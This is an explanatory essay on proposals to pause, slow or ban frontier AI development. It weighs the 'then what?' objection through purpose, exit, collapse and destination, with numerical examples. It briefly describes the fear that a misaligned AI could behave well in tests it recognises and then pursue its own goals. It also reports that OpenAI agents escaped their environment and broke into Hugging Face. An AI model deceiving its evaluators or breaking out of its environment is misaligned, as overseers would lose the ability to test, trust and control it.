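# Pausing frontier AI development and the question of what comes next

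## What proposals to halt or slow AI ask for

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, lately, the heads of AI companies have asked for work on frontier AI to stop or slow down. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The newest in early December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197*, a weekly round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Ordinary AI products, such as translation tools and older chatbots, mostly fall outside the proposals.

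Companies train a frontier model by having computers adjust its internal numbers over and over until its output improves. Training takes compute, meaning chips and the processing power they supply. Engineers count the total in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a small piece of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so some proposals try to ration it.

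Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Many leading companies have said they want to build it within the coming decade.

Many of the people behind these proposals fear superintelligence without alignment. When today's systems misbehave, their makers can usually retrain them or switch them off. A system that had the wrong goals and could outthink its makers might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, then act on its own goals once nobody could stop it. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of the risk vary enormously. In a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab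 Employee Open Letter* (posted as thezvi), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome, describes experts as split between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. These are personal guesses, and no one has a method for measuring the real figure.

Some researchers think work on alignment is going fairly well. In a 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose pointed to companies' success in making language models behave. Her critics replied that a deceptive system would also behave well toward the people with power over it. The dispute is still open, but the optimists' case looked weaker in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In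 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

A halt is a stop of any length to making frontier AI more capable. It is a pause if its backers intend it to end, and a ban if they plan no end. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately limited pace. People in the debate often confuse these terms. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 exchange, thought afterward that many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters had in mind.

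### The range of proposals

The best-known proposal asked for a pause of at least six months, though no leading company paused. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March with 31,810 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Work on weaker systems could continue, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that existing products could stay on the market.

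According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one participant to argue for a six-month pause, although many had signed the open letter calling for it. Most thought the labs needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have no effect. The signatories had wanted to show support for a related proposal that was stronger or cleverer.

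One of those is the conditional pause, in which developers carry on until a test finds something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes how they could all stop together if one of them discovered a dangerous model. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and people who completely disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous can all agree with that statement. Alexander describes a similar idea, the "surgical" pause, which tries to use a limited amount of time when it is most valuable. The leading developers would stop just before the dangerous step, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. They would stay stopped for slightly less than their lead over less careful rivals, so a two-year lead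 would allow a pause of just under two years. A single leading lab could in principle do this alone. However, nobody may know when the dangerous step is near or how long the lead is.

Manheim wanted governments to set up a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Alexander read this as a pause that could last only until the regulator was operating. After that, regulation might be hard to distinguish from a halt, since American regulators approved almost no new nuclear plants for decades.

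Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, would stop any training run above a compute ceiling, regardless of the model's capabilities. They prefer a compute limit to danger tests because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of, while inspectors can measure compute. Proposed limits include 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the training limit in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to know about the cluster before the run began. As engineers find more efficient training methods, a given level of capability takes less compute, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and would have an expert panel keep revising the ceiling, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

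The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which does not exist yet. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories are a more mixed group than those of any earlier letter on AI safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The total number of signatories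 is unclear, as the statement's own site gives 71,390 and the institute's main site gives 134,015.

The institute released a US poll alongside it, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, made the stronger claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who backed the unregulated status quo, but a person can want regulation without having any view on superintelligence.

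Even people who signed the statement interpret differently how much the prohibition would stop. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it simply required adequate safety measures. A supporter writing in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, but did not think it had to imply any particular policy in the short term. Under either reading, companies could keep improving their models for a while, which leaves open who would notice when they had come too close to superintelligence.

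Others want frontier development shut down now, and for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued for this in 2023 and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His colleague Rob Bensinger defended a total stop in the debate that Astral Codex Ten covered, and MIRI has since drafted an international agreement to bring one about. Supporters of a shutdown worry that if a system can deceive its examiners, or is dangerous even inside the laboratory, a regulator who tests models before release would act too late.

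Hardly any prominent figures campaign for what they call a permanent ban. The idea comes up more often among opponents of a pause, who fear that it would become permanent. But some signatories of the 2025 statement gave reasons for opposing superintelligence that would still apply if it were proven safe. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far". People with these views could sign a text that sets conditions for lifting the prohibition and be content if nobody ever met those conditions.

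### Where matters stood in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, much of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 28 July, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026), and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of building their successors, and progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the result. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

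The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development but does not ask anyone to use it. Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. So many people could sign because the wording was modest. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed the same text said he was not in favour of stopping. Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. By one count, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. They included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and thezvi reports that both their companies endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports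 that each lab saw it might need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone.

On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand, align and control them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) describes his remedy as slowing the improvement enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia resisted it.

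Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November, along with news that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wanted him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The question is fair because a treaty with China would answer the first objection but not the other two, which don't depend on who else stops.

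Amodei instead wants a law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, a regulator would block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company also could not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which society could raise as safety methods improve. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Critics see self-interest in these proposals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written in its favour. Both companies have also kept releasing more capable models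 since September.

The US government has declined to slow the field as a whole, but it has held up particular products. Donald Trump posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a Brussels Times opinion piece on the September summit in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another after officials assessed its capabilities.

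At the summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies and promised to meet again in China within two months, but Xi did not agree to slow down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also called for tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as fearmongering. Beijing would understandably be wary of a slowdown when its best-known advocate also wants to keep China behind.

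The deadlock has split advocates over whom to restrict first. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes a verified US–China slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. But the nonprofit's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with American companies and widen the rules later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some support for that order. It estimates that Chinese labs trail by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow closely behind American work, so an American slowdown would slow them too. These figures are rough, and the effect depends heavily on how the US slows down.

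Most of these texts say far more about how to stop than about what follows. The 2023 letter does not explain what should happen if the safety protocols are unfinished after six months. The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition but does not say who would judge whether they have been met. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves open when anyone should use the tools it requests. Amodei would at least give the thresholds to a regulator, but a threshold only determines whether the next model may go ahead. The proposals say little about the kind of future a pause is meant to lead to.

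## The objection and the four questions inside it

Since 2023, people who accept that AI may be dangerous have objected to halting its development by asking "then what?" MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a footnote, MIRI said it wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human systems some day, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

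One reader asked what the extra time was for, and proposed calling the missing process X. Advocates want X to go faster than AI, so the ratio between the two speeds is what matters. People can raise that ratio by slowing AI down or by speeding X up, but they can't tell which is more efficient until someone says what X is. The reader found neither a description of X in the strategy nor an estimate of how hard it would be to speed up.

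The strategy's author had mentioned one candidate, enhancing human intelligence. Even a little more time might be enough to develop ways of doing this, and the smarter people could then make faster progress on alignment. The reader was glad to have a specific idea, but pointed out that MIRI might have access to technical talent that could speed up such projects directly. Someone had already asked a similar question under MIRI's mission and strategy update (2024), about how to divide extra effort between international cooperation to halt AI and faster cognitive enhancement.

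Scott Alexander made a different argument in his 2023 summary for Astral Codex Ten. After a six-month pause, he wrote, "we're more or less where we are right now", except that computers have improved, so AI may advance in one sudden jump, and rivals who ignored the pause have caught up. The developers who care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they lose ground to those who care least. The one benefit he counted was extra time for alignment research and political preparation, but he thought a simple pause would use it badly, since it isn't timed to suit the research and comes with no political plan.

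Alexander was still willing to consider some pauses, including one lasting until a regulator is ready. His argument applies to a pause with an end date and few other conditions. It is weaker if every leading country joins, because then nobody catches up.

David Krueger, who wants to stop AI, lists many such questions in *What happens after we stop AI* and argues that people can answer them after the stop. A reader objected that stopping without a plan is bad policy, given how widely people already use AI and how much capital they have invested in it. Since most of the proposals spare existing products, a halt would threaten investors more than users.

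The objection "Then what?" combines at least four questions. What should the time gained by a halt be used for (purpose)? How does the halt end (exit)? What happens if it fails (collapse)? What future should it lead to (destination)? Each supports a different argument against a halt.

### Purpose

The argument about X runs as follows:

1. A halt only delays dangerous AI, so its value depends on some process X that makes progress in the meantime.
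2. X must get far enough before dangerous AI arrives.
3. Speeding up X may achieve this more cheaply than delaying AI.
4. Advocates have not said what X is, so nobody can compare the costs.

Therefore, nobody can tell whether a halt is worth its price.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose X would take 30 years at its current speed and dangerous AI is five years away. People could delay AI by 25 years or make X go six times as fast. If X needed only six years, a one-year delay or a 20% increase in speed would be enough. Which is easier depends on what X is. Funders can hire more alignment researchers, but they can't make children grow up faster, so if X meant raising a generation of cleverer people, only a delay would help. For other kinds of X, governments could also combine a delay with faster progress.

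The ratio makes less sense for a complete halt. When AI doesn't advance at all, even a very slow X will finish if the halt lasts long enough.

Premise 4 is less true than it was in 2024. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith asks "But time for what?" His main answer is alignment research, including research done by AI systems. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) One participant in the discussion of Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a pause would be useful only insofar as people used it to set up governance that reduced risk afterward.

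Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, rejects premise 1. She told Alexander that campaigners mostly want a long pause in which alignment research might work, or effective regulations might take shape, or people at least don't die if alignment is impossible. On this view, an extra year is valuable even if nobody makes progress during it. But if X never arrives, the danger will be just as great whenever the pause ends, so the pause would have to continue indefinitely.

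### Exit

1. A temporary halt succeeds only if development restarts when it is safe enough.
2. If nobody has chosen a test and a judge beforehand, whoever holds power at the time will decide under pressure from companies, voters and rival states, and may restart too early or never.
3. People can choose a better test and judge before a halt than during one.

Therefore, they should settle the exit before the halt begins.

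There are good reasons to believe premise 2. According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". She also expected the participating countries to clash over the timing, perhaps violently, while progress elsewhere pressured them to restart. Matthew Barnett suggested in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a society might instead keep extending the pause.

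Premise 3 is more doubtful, and the conclusion depends on it. Governments that want a strict test can refuse to agree to a halt without one, and they may lose that leverage once the halt begins. But researchers will probably know more about AI after ten years of study, and a test written today might measure the wrong things.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys existing treaties, recommends a compromise for one example scenario. The parties would agree to a halt of fixed length and set up a new organisation at the start. At the end of the halt, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. Advocates who adopted this plan could say who would set the conditions, and when, without having to set them themselves.

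### Collapse

1. A halt may fail because a party cheats, withdraws openly or gives up when outsiders catch up.
2. While it lasts, chips and better methods may accumulate, and careful developers may lose their lead.
3. These changes would make the race that follows a failure more dangerous than the race that the halt interrupted.
4. Failure is likely enough for this added danger to outweigh the safety gained in the meantime.

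Therefore, a halt would be worse than continuing.

Supporters of a halt largely accept premise 1. MIRI acknowledges that secret facilities may undermine its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and that the treaty would not withstand a new kind of AI that needed far less compute. PauseAI warns that a pause can backfire if governments implement it badly.

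The argument depends most on premise 3. If that premise is false, a failed halt returns the world to roughly where it was, plus any safety work finished in the meantime. The premise is plausible for some designs. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while the countries kept building up compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times as fast. Total compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033, so if the deal broke down that year, the explosion would be 25 times as fast. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast.

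Those figures extrapolate one rough estimate across several orders of magnitude. They also apply to a deal that deliberately lets compute grow, partly because more compute could help researchers make AI safer. If governments also limited the number of chips, AI progress would be less rapid after a breakdown of the deal.

### Destination

1. Supporters of a halt want different futures, from safe superintelligence later on to no superintelligence ever.
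2. These futures require different decisions during the halt, such as which research to allow and who should control the results.
3. If supporters don't choose a destination, they may make those decisions by accident and end up with a future that most people would have refused.

Therefore, advocates should describe the future they want before they ask the public to accept a halt.

The disagreement in premise 1 is easy to find. MIRI thinks it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, while some signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence see no need for them. PauseAI would allow even safe, controllable superintelligence only under "strong democratic control". Carlsmith thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and that in practice no halt will be strict enough to make giving it up possible.

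The conclusion mainly depends on premise 2. If the first ten years of a halt would be the same regardless of the long-term goal, people could take those ten years to choose the goal. But some early decisions would probably depend on it. For example, Carlsmith wants researchers to keep studying real AI systems during a halt so they can learn to make the next ones safe. Someone who never wants superintelligence has much less reason to accept the risk of that research.

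The reader who criticised Krueger had a political reason to start with the goal. The reader thought campaigners need to offer people a brighter future, and "stop AI" only promises that things will get worse more slowly. The reader suggested asking what AI should do, then stopping everything else.

### Why one answer is not enough

An advocate can answer one of the four questions well and have no answer to the others. A government might halt AI for the clear purpose of allowing time for human enhancement, but have no exit because it never decided how much enhancement would be enough. A six-month pause has an exit date that anyone can check, but the date doesn't stop a company from resuming work after one month. Plan A has a purpose and a destination, which is safely built superintelligence, but Forethought still worries about what would happen if the deal broke down.

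People who want a permanent ban have already chosen their destination, so they don't need an exit and hardly need an X. But the collapse question is hardest for them, because their ban would have to hold forever.

The answers affect one another. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, which is one reason he prefers alignment research to slower projects such as human enhancement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the opposite approach. It argues that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it proposes a halt that could last much longer.

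### Worse than continuing, or merely unfinished

Critics often conflate two conclusions: that halting without answers would be worse than continuing, and that nobody should support a halt until there are answers.

To show that a halt would be worse, a critic has to estimate how both paths would turn out. Critics who make the collapse argument try to do this. Those who make the argument about X also compare outcomes, but they add a third option, continuing with AI and putting more effort into X. A critic who withholds support until advocates have answers doesn't need these estimates. Critics who make the exit and destination arguments take this position, claiming only that the people who want a change owe everyone else an explanation.

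People can accept either conclusion without the other. Someone might think that even a badly planned halt would probably be better than a race, but refuse to support it because insisting on answers could lead to a better halt. Someone else might think an unplanned halt would be a disaster, but still campaign for a halt today because they expect governments to work out the plan during negotiations.

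It is reasonable to demand a lot from advocates, because a halt would be expensive and governments would have to impose it on people who disagree. Answers may also help their cause. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt without a serious plan for approving later systems, although he acknowledges that "shut it all down" has the advantage of simplicity.

But people can support a halt in many ways, which don't all require the same answers. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that countries could begin negotiating a treaty and sign only if enough others agreed, so doubts about China are no reason to avoid talks. A missing exit plan is no reason to avoid them either. A government needs most of the answers before it closes data centres, but only a few before it funds research on inspecting them.

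### Whether continuing has a better answer

Advocates of a halt can reply that supporters of continued development have no answer to "then what?" either. One commenter on MIRI's strategy complained that nobody had "anything resembling a GOOD vision of the future" with a technology that companies were developing at breakneck pace. The commenter thought optimists offered only an assurance that AI would turn out like every earlier invention. Carlsmith argues that opponents of restraint who admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down are in effect saying, for that case, "our plan is to die".

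This reply works against critics who demand complete answers before anyone supports a halt. By the same standard, nobody could support continuing either. Since AI development will either continue or not, the demand can't settle the matter, and people have to compare two uncertain options.

A defender of continuing development might say that this path is easier to correct, because governments can always halt it later. MIRI's drafters respond that no one can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments that wait may act too late.

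The reply does not show that a halt would be the better option. In a hypothetical example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. A country that cares only about survival should hold back if its rival does, since the risk is then 10% rather than 50%, and rush if its rival rushes, since the risk is then 50% rather than 60%.

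Now let *p* be the chance that the halt fails and the rival builds superintelligence first. The risk of joining the halt is then

10% × (1 − *p*) + 60% × *p* = 10% + 50% × *p*.

This is less than 50% if *p* is below 80%, so on these numbers even a shaky halt is better than rushing and winning. But if the halt lets chips accumulate, so that a failure carries a 90% risk instead of 60%, the halt is better only if *p* is below 50%. The result also depends on the 10%, which assumes that people use the time well and restart at the right moment.

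People who think the danger is small start from very different estimates. Another commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and said several people at MIRI put it above 80%. He also expected AI to be very good for people alive today. He therefore has an answer to "then what?" if development continues, and on his view a halt would remove less risk and postpone more benefits.

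Other dangers can also change the result. In a reply on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a critic argued that different assumptions can lead to either "should pause indefinitely" or "should never pause for any length of time". The critic worried that heavy regulation might make permanent totalitarianism more likely while barely reducing the risk from AI with the wrong goals. In that case, a halt could do more harm than good even if it never collapsed.

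## The case for stopping first and planning later

David Krueger would stop AI first and leave "then what?" until afterward. By stopping AI, he means an indefinite global pause. Krueger is a professor at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI, according to the biographical note to his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026).

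In *What happens after we stop AI*, Krueger compares the situation to a house fire. People whose house is burning put out the fire before considering whether to keep living there. Then they check that nothing is still smouldering, assess the damage (including any they did while fighting the fire), find out how it started, and decide whether to turn the stove back on. Krueger wants people to deal with AI in the same order.

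Besides arguing that stopping is urgent, Krueger thinks many people could agree on stopping AI while disagreeing about what role it should have in society. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* lists worries that have little to do with extinction, such as unemployment, mass surveillance, concentrated power and a future in which humans no longer matter. People who fear for their jobs will hardly be reassured to hear that companies have their AI under control, but they could support a stop, and so could people who fear extinction. A more detailed plan might lose some of these supporters. For example, giving a government body authority over AI would put off those who fear concentrated power. Krueger also expects the public to trust a simple rule more than a technical scheme that only experts can follow.

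Krueger also wants everyone to have a say in what follows a pause, and thinks most people will need time to learn enough about AI to take part. If advocates settled the plan now, a small group of specialists would have to write it. He has some proposals for the pause, mostly social reforms, but his support for stopping doesn't depend on them.

The coalition argument is a strong account of how a halt might begin but a weaker one of how it would continue. Once development stopped, someone would have to decide which research to permit and which existing products to restrict. People who fear unemployment might want limits on AI that companies already sell, while people who fear superintelligence might want researchers to keep experimenting on advanced systems. Any decision would disappoint some of the halt's supporters, and the halt might not last without them.

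One reader of *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* thought Americans trust their government too little to let it remove what looks like the economy's only healthy industry. Another reader replied that this distrust is a reason to prefer stopping AI to regulating it, because stopping it takes less skill.

### Keeping the choice open

In *Stop AI*, Krueger accepts that nobody knows whether the worst outcomes will happen, but says this "just means we shouldn't risk it". Uncertainty alone can't establish that, since nobody knows all the consequences of stopping either. In economists' more careful version of the argument, if a halt can be lifted but continuing might do permanent damage, then halting preserves a choice that continuing might eliminate.

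The classic statements come from two papers on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticised treating uncertain environmental damage as if people knew its size. They showed that when development can't be undone and people may learn more later, it isn't enough for a project's expected benefits to exceed its expected costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

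An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a road is worth 60, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The forest's average value is 50, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. Now suppose the planner can wait to find out what the forest is worth, then keep it if it is worth 100 and build the road if it is worth nothing. The average result is 80, so waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that average by less than 20.

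That extra 20 comes entirely from being able to act on new information. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions. If the planner learns nothing by waiting, the best result is still 60, and the delay brings only losses.

AI development clearly meets the condition of uncertainty. It also meets the condition of irreversibility in the worst cases, because nobody can undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Smaller steps can also be hard to reverse, since a company can't recall a training method once rivals have copied it. However, most training runs have done no permanent damage, and the option argument is much stronger for a run that would. Because nobody knows which run that is, it favours stopping some distance before the suspected danger.

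It is less clear that a halt is reversible. People who die during it will not benefit from any medicine that AI might have helped discover. Officials may also leave a restriction in place long after they should have lifted it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of strep A vaccines. US regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterial infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

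Krueger's version of a halt would be especially hard to reverse. He thinks getting rid of advanced AI chips could come to seem moderate. A reader of *Stop AI* understood him to want an international agreement that dismantled the whole supply chain for computing, and feared that this would leave society unable to progress technologically. Countries that keep their chips and factories can easily end the halt when it is safe, but they can just as easily break it. Destroying the chips and factories makes the halt more secure but gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for waiting.

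The third condition, learning, depends on what happens during the halt. Gan (2026) examines this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* by modeling an AI company that divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying development by more than a year, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

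Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. On those numbers, the most capable system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months when the company uses all its compute for safety, so the work would take roughly 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both meet the cap and keep the delay within a year.

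One of Gan's policies resembles stopping first. The company does only safety research for a time, then follows its original development path. The chance of catastrophe is 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work. At full speed, with safety research as productive as Gan assumes, the chance is 75%. The company's customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. These percentages depend on guesses, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

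But the model shows a gap in the plan to stop first and think later. In one kind of pause that Gan considers, companies use all their compute to serve customers. They do no safety research, so they learn nothing that would make the next system safer, and they still run whatever risks their existing models pose. Krueger can leave most questions about the purpose of a halt until after it begins, but someone must ensure from the start that people are learning something useful.

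A halt could also prevent some learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, in which people understand an existing technology better over time, from learning by doing, in which they discover its effects by expanding it. Learning by doing is risky when an expansion can't be reversed, and learning by waiting delays the benefits. Their model has one company and one regulator. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or takes a larger share of the gains.

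They conclude that the regulator should cap how far the technology may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. She sets the cap where she would stop if she ran the company herself, which prevents the company from going faster. If the company chooses to go slower, it has probably learned something bad, and since it is less cautious than society, society benefits from its slowing down too. Of all possible rules, including taxes, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. Waiting is even more valuable if people can use the time to make the technology less harmful.

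Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore agree that restraint now preserves the choice to halt later. But their argument supports a complete stop only when the evidence is bad enough to lower the speed limit to zero. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, the lack of harm would be weak evidence against the letter. If its signatories had been right to see a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 90% chance of no disaster.

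*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A seriously ill person hoping for an AI-assisted cure might be in that position.

### How likely a halt must be to hold

The road example leaves out the important risk that a halt agreed by governments won't last. A planner who decides to wait can be sure that the forest will still be there next year.

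Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the world has a 60% chance of a good outcome if AI development continues. If governments impose a halt and it holds until people are ready to resume safely, the chance is 85%. If it collapses into a more dangerous race, the chance is only 45%. Let *p* now be the probability that the halt holds. The chance of a good outcome with a halt is then

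85% × *p* + 45% × (1 − *p*) = 45% + 40% × *p*.

This exceeds 60% if *p* is greater than 37.5%. If a collapse would leave only a 30% chance of a good outcome, the halt has to hold with a probability of about 55%. In general, when *C* is the chance of a good outcome if development continues, *H* the chance if a halt holds and *F* the chance if it fails, the halt is better when

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*),

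provided that *H* is greater than both of the others.

If people use the time badly or restart too early, *H* might be only 70%, which raises the threshold considerably:

| Good outcome if the halt holds | Good outcome if it collapses | The halt must hold with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 85% | 30% | about 55% |
| 70% | 45% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% |

Krueger can therefore postpone choosing a purpose, an exit and a destination, but he still has to guess how well people will choose them. The collapse question is harder to postpone because governments need estimates of *p* and *F* to decide whether to begin. The decisions that most affect both numbers, such as whether to limit chips and how to inspect data centres, also belong in the original agreement.

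The result also depends on *C*. If someone thinks development has a 90% chance of going well, no halt in the table is worthwhile, even one that is certain to hold. If they put that chance at 40%, even a halt that is certain to collapse is an improvement if development then has a 45% chance of going well. Krueger's fire analogy makes sense to people with estimates near 40%.

These calculations compare a halt with no halt, but governments could also plan first and stop later. Suppose a halt today has a 50% chance of holding, which gives a 65% chance of a good outcome in the original example. A year of planning raises the chance of holding to 60% and the chance of a good outcome to 69%. But development continues during that year and may cause an irreversible disaster. Stopping immediately is better if the chance of such a disaster is above roughly 6%. Anyone who thinks the dangerous systems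 are several years away would put the chance below that and favor planning first. Governments would probably also need many months to negotiate a halt, and advocates could plan during that time without delaying it.

### Where the fire analogy breaks down

A fire that has been put out usually stays out, though Krueger allows that it may smoulder. A halt to AI development would take much more work to maintain. The companies would still have their engineers and, unless governments removed the chips, most of their equipment. Every participating country would have to keep refusing to resume for as long as the halt lasted, even under new leaders and in worse economic conditions.

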